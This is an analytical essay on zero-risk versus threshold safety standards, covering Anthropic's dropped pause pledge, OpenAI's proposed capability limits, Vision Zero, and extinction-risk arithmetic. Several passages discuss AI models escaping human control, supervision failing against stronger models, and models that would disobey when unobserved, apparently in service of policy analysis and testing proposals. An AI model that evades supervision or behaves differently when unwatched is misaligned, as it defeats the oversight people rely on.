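| If safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready | Pause or delay, unless the escape clause applies | Anthropic decides and explains its reasons; it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
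| Safeguards already in use | Required | Still required |
| Protection against theft by foreign states | Promised for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for higher safety levels | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Public reporting | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

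The new Risk Reports cover every model Anthropic has released, along with internal models that pose significant extra risks. In each report, the company must describe the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version of the report.

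The roadmap's goals are meant to be ambitious but achievable. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them by launching a set of experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how long it keeps data. The company could meet both goals by starting or writing something, so meeting them is little evidence of how much safer its models had become.

The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter and amount to a compulsory safety case. Developers of the most capable models should make a "strong argument" that their systems won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and outside bodies should judge whether it is good enough. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay a model until it can make such an argument, but only while it believes it has a significant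 lead.

### The reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

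Whether that is true depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors and how much it influences them. Suppose that a careful company adds 0.4 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that each of three competitors adds 1.2. The total is

0.4 + 3 × 1.2 = 4 in 1,000.

If the careful company stops, the total falls to 3.6. But if the other three become 11% more dangerous, perhaps because they no longer have a careful competitor to copy, the total returns to 4 and the pause achieves nothing. If all four companies were equally dangerous, the remaining three would have to become 33% more dangerous to cancel the benefit. The argument against pausing is therefore stronger for a company that is much safer than its competitors, and every company has reason to think it is the safe one.

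This calculation also leaves out how a pause would affect everyone else's beliefs. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have pushed governments to act. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

A second reason was that some safeguards were out of reach. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stresses how much work the level 3 protections took. He also says that no company can currently reach RAND's highest security level. But under the old policy, a missing safeguard was supposed to cause a pause. It is a reason to change the policy only if a pause is unacceptable, so this reason depends on the first one.

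The third reason is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause or take very costly precautions. The EPA had a similar incentive not to list hazardous air pollutants. Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold could also be hard. One of the old thresholds was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

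There is no evidence that the decision about Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though its policy didn't require one. But the people who decided whether the duty applied worked for the company that would have to carry it out. Anthropic dealt with this conflict of interest by making the consequences of crossing a threshold milder. It could instead have kept them and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed one.

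### Open revision or abandonment

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In a second post on the new policy, he says many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but that would be little comfort to someone who had taken a job there because of the pause commitment.

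Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, then became more positive. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return, and point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that if competition is the problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation. But they value the new reports and roadmap, and note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

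Williams and Freund base their view mainly on comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, the option they prefer. They are probably right that a company shouldn't keep a promise it doesn't expect to honour. But Anthropic could have dropped the pledge to pause and still promised more than it did. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

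Anthropic announced the February rewrite, published the new text and gave its reasons, unlike the FDA, which quietly abandoned "no residue" by reinterpreting it. Some earlier changes attracted less notice. The wider escape clause of 2024 was in a footnote. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. That May, the month it first put its level 3 safeguards into force, it amended another footnote to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard. Anthropic recorded both 2025 changes in a public log, which most people who had heard of the pledge would never have read.

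"Open abandonment" therefore fairly describes what happened to the pause. The rest of the policy survived, and Anthropic has kept revising it, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. Not every revision weakened it. In April, for example, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

### The delays of late 2026

Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He says that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he presented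 the news as the second part of a September essay that had called for slower AI development. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can slow down without a binding rule when its leaders want to, but not that flexible commitments work better than absolute ones. Anthropic never announced a pause in the 29 months of the old pledge, but its models were much less capable for most of that time, and it had not declared that any of them required safeguards it didn't have. The old policy might also have required a longer delay in November than the one Anthropic chose.

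It also weakens the argument from competition, at least for short delays. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. Anthropic evidently thought the delay was worthwhile even though nobody had promised to wait for it. A pause of a year or more would use up the whole lead, and the old pledge had no time limit.

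Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept a flexible commitment. Amodei says Anthropic delayed training because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. If training begins in January, the public will need some way to know whether the company reached that standard or just stopped waiting. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees, and they may be able to tell.

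Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very small. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023, the company had tied a pause to tests and safeguards that it described in some detail, whereas the new promise depends only on what its leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

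### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed a different kind of commitment. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. The proposal is thus a series of capability thresholds that OpenAI expects companies to pass eventually.

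A limit needs a unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity would be 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which in this case is

ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

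A better model has a lower loss, so companies might agree, for instance, not to train a model with a loss below 1.9 until they could monitor its behaviour to a specified standard. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI published its figures even though they would help competitors see where it stood.

A number like this would leave less room for the subjective judgements that troubled Anthropic in February. If everyone used the same test text, a company could hardly claim that its model hadn't reached a threshold when the loss showed that it had. Anthropic itself suggested in 2023 using loss to track effective compute, and so to decide when to run its tests.

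Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures too in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. These drawbacks matter less when loss only determines when to run a test, as in 2023, because a misleading figure then leads to a badly timed test. If loss determined when a company had to stop, a misleading figure could let a dangerous model through.

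Even a perfect measure would not solve the problem that ended Anthropic's pledge. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the common limits individually, so one that refused could still overtake the rest. Amodei wants legislation to govern the pace of AI development for everyone. Under a legal limit, companies could no longer use the excuse that competitors are not bound by it, at least within the country that passed the law.

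## Where a demand for zero holds up

A demand for zero works well when it bans an act that outsiders can observe. It can also work as a goal that officials approach but never reach. Human extinction is the hardest case because even people who accept some risk may want a limit so low that no developer could currently show that a very powerful AI system meets it.

### Banning an act instead of a risk

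In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of the three has tested in those places since. Other countries could check compliance, because an explosion in the open air spreads fallout that they can detect. The negotiators left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

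The same treaty also sets a zero limit on a result, forbidding any underground test that causes radioactive debris to leave the country's territory. Nobody can be sure in advance that a test won't leak, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule. Both countries kept testing underground anyway, and they obeyed this rule far less faithfully than the treaty's ban on an act.

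A ban on an act fails if outsiders can't see the act. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is just as absolute, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

The EU's AI Act has banned a list of practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table gives four of them in simplified form.

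| Banned practice | What officials have to establish |
|---|---|
| Reading emotions at work or school | The system infers emotions from faces, voices or other bodily data, and not for medical or safety reasons |
| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | The developer collected the pictures from the internet or security cameras without targeting anyone |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits |
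| Manipulating people | The technique distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to |

Officials can enforce the first two bans by finding out what the software does and where the pictures came from. The Dutch data protection authority had already fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, under older privacy law, for building a database of more than 30 billion photos. The authority didn't have to estimate how likely it was that the people pictured would be harmed. The ban on manipulation does require such an estimate, because it permits manipulation when the likely harm is minor. The Act lists it among the prohibitions, but it works more like a risk-tolerance standard.

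Banning an act doesn't reduce the harm to zero. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban on reading emotions doesn't cover software that judges mood from the content of written messages, so an employer could switch from analysing voices to analysing emails. The ban also rules out some systems that would have hurt nobody. Legislators accept both drawbacks in return for a rule that companies can understand and officials can enforce.

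### Sweden's Vision Zero

In 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Planners assume that drivers will make mistakes and try to build roads on which those mistakes don't kill. For example, they prefer roundabouts to traffic lights because crashes at roundabouts happen at lower speeds, even though there can be more of them.

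The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021) describes how Sweden applied this idea to roads with a limit of 90 km/h. Officials planned to lower the limit to 80 on about 2,200 kilometres of these roads. On about 400 more, they planned to install a barrier between opposing traffic and raise the limit to 100. The barrier makes a driver who drifts across the road much less likely to hit an oncoming car. The approach doesn't depend on drivers becoming more obedient. This matters because only 49% of traffic on state roads kept to the limit in 2020, about the same as in 1996.

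The next table combines the International Transport Forum's figures with the latest official ones, from Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026).

| Year | Road deaths in Sweden | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 772 | 9.1 |
| 2000 | 591 | 6.7 |
| 2010 | 266 | 2.8 |
| 2020 | 204 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 203 | 1.9 |

Sweden's 203 road deaths in 2025 were the fewest since the Second World War. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* reports that Sweden had the lowest road death rate in the EU.

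Vision Zero can't explain the whole decline, because deaths had been falling since they peaked at 1,313 a year in 1965 and 1966. The death rate fell by about 3% a year in the 1990s, 8% a year in the 2000s and 3% a year in the 2010s. The faster fall in the 2000s is consistent with the policy having made a difference, but cars also became safer in those years. Sweden also stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010, which contributed a little to the recorded decline. There were 21 such suicides in 2024, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025). Adding the same number to the 2010 total would raise that year's rate only from 2.8 to about 3.0.

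Some of the best evidence comes from Norway, which has based its road safety work on its own Vision Zero since 2001. Elvik and Nævestad, in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, conclude that the method behind the policy has very probably made Norway's roads safer than they would otherwise have been. They admit that they can't prove this with their statistical models. Their judgement carries some weight because Rune Elvik was one of Vision Zero's early critics.

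Progress in Sweden has since slowed. The government wants no more than 133 deaths in 2030. To get there from 203, it would have to cut deaths by about 8% a year, as fast as in the 2000s.

### Weaker results in American cities

Many American cities adopted the same goal, with much less success. In *Examining a Lost Decade for Traffic Safety in Large US Cities*, Schneider, Barbee and colleagues compared 17 large cities that adopted Vision Zero between 2012 and 2016 with 83 that didn't. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, the death rate rose by 15% in the Vision Zero cities and 40% in the others. Among the Vision Zero cities, it fell only in New York, Boston and San Francisco.

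Even the smaller increase may not be due to the policy, because the cities that adopted it tended to be denser or richer, and such cities have safer roads anyway. After Schneider and colleagues adjusted for this, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time.

*Monday's Headlines* (Aued, 2025) cites a bleaker Washington Post finding that traffic deaths had stayed the same or risen in all but one of 27 Vision Zero cities. But *The auto industry vs people's lives, chapter 915* (The Daily Parker, 2025) quotes the Post's text, which refers only to pedestrian death rates. This probably explains why the Post found fewer successes than Schneider and colleagues, who counted everyone killed on the roads.

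The Post blames hostile drivers, half-hearted local leaders and a lack of money. According to Smart Cities Dive, an audit in Los Angeles reached a similar conclusion after traffic deaths there rose from 240 in 2015, when the city adopted Vision Zero, to 303 in 2024. Supporters reply that the policy works where cities pay for it. Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities are Investing, Vision Zero is Working* (2025) cites Orlando, where deaths fell by nearly 40%. Leah Shahum, who founded a network that promotes the policy, says in WHYY's *Vision Zero marks a milestone* that no American city has truly committed to it.

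That defence is too convenient if supporters decide which cities were committed only after seeing the results. They could avoid this by defining commitment in advance, for instance as a minimum amount of spending per resident or length of rebuilt road. Shahum is surely right, though, that a city can easily adopt Vision Zero as a slogan, and in a city that does only this, the goal is as symbolic as an unenforced statute.

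### Whether an unreachable goal is rational

Sweden will probably never have a year without a road death, and critics have argued that it makes no sense to pursue a goal nobody can reach. The safety consultant Robert Long argued in 2012 that absolute goals in mining and construction make workers frustrated and cynical because they know they will fail. Edvardsson Björnberg (2008), in *Utopian Goals*, examines four objections of this kind and cautiously defends such goals.

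Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) tested Sweden's Vision Zero policy against a list of criteria for rational goals and concluded that it is not irrational. A useful goal has to set a direction, an endpoint and a date. Vision Zero sets the first two but no date, so officials have added interim targets. A goal also doesn't have to be fully achievable, as long as people can get closer to it. For example, few people would call it irrational for a police force to aim for no murders.

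Sweden's experience counts against Long's prediction, at least for governments. The country missed its first interim target, of at most 270 deaths in 2007, by a wide margin. Officials didn't give up, and deaths fell below that level three years later. A construction worker who loses a bonus after every accident might instead stop reporting injuries.

A second objection, raised by Elvik in 1999, is that a government determined to eliminate road deaths could increase deaths overall by taking money from other lifesaving work. Suppose a new barrier would cost £20 million for each life it saved, while a hospital could save a life for £1 million. For each person the barrier saved, the government would give up the chance to save 20. This is a good argument against giving road safety unlimited priority, but Sweden doesn't do that. Its officials still estimate the cost of crashes partly from what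 people would pay to avoid them, and put the total for 2017 at 2.6% of national income. Supporters of Vision Zero accept compromises over cost as temporary, to be revisited when a better or cheaper measure becomes available. ALARP works in much the same way.

Vision Zero's vagueness is a more serious problem. In *Nullvisjonen og Safe System*, Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2025) reviewed 106 studies and found that it is often unclear how to put the approach into practice. They suggest there may be as many versions of Vision Zero as there are places that adopt it.

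A similar goal would suit some AI systems. A regulator could let a medical system stay in use, investigate every serious harm and require the company to prevent the next one. The goal would not suit a system that could kill everyone, since regulators could not learn from the first accident.

### When the harm is human extinction

There are about 8 billion people alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means

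8,000,000,000 × 1/100 = 80 million expected deaths.

Even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, more than 50 times the number of people who die in commercial aviation each year. That number excludes everyone who would otherwise be born later.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested in interviews that regulators should limit the risk of extinction from AI to something like one in 100 million a year. That limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year, about half of aviation's toll, so it isn't extreme by the standards of ordinary safety law. But the forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or about one in 20,000 a year, which is 5,000 times Russell's limit. The tournament's AI experts gave 3%, which is about 40,000 times the limit.

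Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote one of the proposals for provably safe AI, wants companies to calculate the chance of losing control before they build superintelligence. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a 1959 magazine interview, Compton recalled that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

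In 2025, Tegmark and three students published a calculation of this kind. They had AI models play games in which a weaker model tried to supervise a stronger one, and used the scores to predict how often supervision would succeed as the gap in ability grew. When the gap was large enough that the stronger side would win about 91% of chess games, supervision succeeded roughly half the time in a debating game and about 10% of the time in some others. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control in a race to superintelligence above 90%.

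Tegmark's figure is much less well supported than the physicists' was, because it depends on whether simple games resemble the control of a superintelligence. The bomb's designers could use well-tested laws to show that a nuclear fire in the air would lose energy faster than it produced it, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, later said that the danger had never been real. Still, a company that rejects Tegmark's figure could do its own calculation and publish the result.

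A company would find it very hard to get such a calculation below Russell's limit, because it would also have to allow for mistakes in its own reasoning. Suppose that a company has an argument that its system's risk of causing extinction is one in a million. Reviewers are 99% sure that the argument is sound, and think the risk is 10% if it isn't. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10 ≈ 1 in 1,000.

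Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the safety argument is wrong. To conclude that the risk meets a limit of one in 100 million, reviewers would have to believe the chance of a mistake was below one in 10 million, and nobody can be that sure of a complicated argument about a new technology.

Independent evidence can help show that a technology is safe. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. The Earth's survival was good evidence that the collider was safe even if the physicists' theories were wrong, but there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence.

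On present evidence, then, a limit like Russell's would forbid superintelligence, just as a zero-risk standard would. But the two rules would treat other systems differently. Nobody can prove that a spam filter has no chance of contributing to extinction, so a zero-risk standard, taken literally, would ban it. Under Russell's limit, a regulator could approve the filter quickly. The limit would also let developers of superintelligence go ahead if they someday had good enough evidence that they met it.

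### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under the proposal, the ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that companies will develop superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports developing it. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

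The statement doesn't clearly demand zero risk, since "safely" can allow for some. Its signatories seem to disagree on this point. Russell describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants scientists to find out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is much closer to a demand for zero risk. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need for superintelligence at all. The wording is loose enough for all of them to sign, but a legislature that turned it into law would have to decide whose version to adopt.

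A ban on superintelligence would also have to name an act that inspectors could observe. A company might not know that a model was superintelligent until it had finished training it, and by then the ban would have failed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses this problem by proposing an international treaty on chips. Nobody could own more than a few advanced AI chips, perhaps eight of the best from 2024, without international monitoring. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so inspectors could look for them much as they look for uranium.

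Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't choose what AI systems will want, because they grow the systems through training instead of designing them. They argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have reasons to take resources that people need, and the ability to do it. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will almost certainly die. This case doesn't rest on a small chance of an enormous loss. If they are right, building such a system would exceed the law's limit whether the law tolerates a risk of one in a billion or one in ten.

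The argument's weak point is its confidence. Each step is plausible, but someone who gave each of four independent steps an 80% chance of being true would put the conclusion at

0.8^4 ≈ 41%.

A person who reached that figure would still have strong reason to support the treaty. Someone who gave each step a 25% chance would get 0.4%, about the same as the tournament forecasters' estimate, and would have to weigh the treaty's drawbacks more carefully.

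### The cost of delay

Superintelligence might also cure diseases, in which case people would die while they waited for it. The economist Charles Jones weighs growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes people 10% richer every year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. People value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI therefore costs them the equivalent of

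1% × 6 = 6%

of a year's consumption and gains them 10%, so they carry on. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra goods, and they stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume.

How soon they stop depends on how much they enjoy getting richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a common alternative assumption, that the benefit of extra wealth fades faster, they stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. But if AI also halves death rates, Jones finds that even people for whom the benefit fades faster would accept a risk of around 25%, because the appeal of longer life fades more slowly than the appeal of more money.

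The philosopher Nick Bostrom pushes this reasoning further in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, the condition being old age. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people might live for about 1,400 years, and someone who wanted to maximise their own expected lifespan would accept any risk of extinction *p* for which

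(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk up to 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only ten years to each life, the same person would accept no more than 20%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend going ahead at 97%, because waiting could make the launch safer. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A rough calculation shows how long a delay could be justified. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the population, die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save lives overall only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Removing the forecasters' entire 0.38% risk would justify a delay of up to about six months, and removing the experts' 3% would justify up to four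 years. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delays could be ten times as long.

Most Australians in the SARA survey supported waiting ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If we treat that catastrophe as extinction, the calculation above justifies a six-year delay on the most hopeful assumption, that superintelligence would end all death. It justifies the full ten years if superintelligence would prevent 60% of deaths or fewer. So a ten-year delay is reasonable for anyone who doubts that AI will abolish most causes of death.

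All these calculations count only people alive now. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future generations count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people could live in the future. On that view, almost any delay that makes extinction less likely is worth it. Consent is another difficulty. A 70-year-old with cancer might gladly accept a 20% risk of death in exchange for a cure, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the same gamble on the patient's grandchildren.

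Neither side's argument leads to a risk limit of exactly zero. Those who count future people should still want superintelligence eventually if it would protect humanity from other dangers, and should stop waiting once further delay no longer reduces the risk of extinction.

### Making developers prove their case

Most people who want strict rules for advanced AI also want developers to be required to prove that their systems are safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes a detailed version of this requirement. A regulator would choose the risks and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stay below those limits. The examples include a 1 in 100,000 chance of AI escaping human control and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock.

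These are risk thresholds, so the developer would not have to be certain of anything. They are only illustrations, and the first, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control, is rather loose. If losing control killed everyone, that chance would mean 80,000 expected deaths. The limit also has no time period, so it could apply to each year or each model.

Placing the burden of proof on developers determines what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe, as is usual with new AI systems. It also gives developers, who have the most knowledge and money, a reason to find out. The makers of the fungicide mancozeb tested washed raisins when they were about to lose a market. An AI company that can sell its model until a regulator proves it dangerous has little reason to fund a study that might prove the danger.

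*Affirmative safety* suggests a design for such a study. Suppose a company claims it can tell from a model's internal workings whether the model is deceiving its developers. Testers could train 100 models that all behave identically, including some that would disobey if they thought nobody was watching, and ask the company to identify those. If the company failed, it could not rely on its method as evidence. Passing would provide good evidence about those kinds of deception, but not about kinds the testers hadn't thought of.

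Regulators would also have to say how sure a developer must be. Suppose that the limit is 1 in 100,000, and that the evidence makes it 70% likely that a system meets it. This would be enough in an ordinary civil lawsuit, where the winning side needs only to be more likely right than wrong. But if there is a 30% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is at least

0.3 × 1/100 = 3 in 1,000,

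or 300 times the limit. For catastrophic risks, it would be safer to apply the limit to this overall figure, so that a developer's doubts about its own evidence count against it.

Someone independent then has to judge the evidence and be able to refuse. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that food and drug companies can't be the only judges of their own products' safety. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google had chosen that threshold, judged whether the model had passed it and decided what to do next. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set such thresholds, and they want withholding a model to be a real option.
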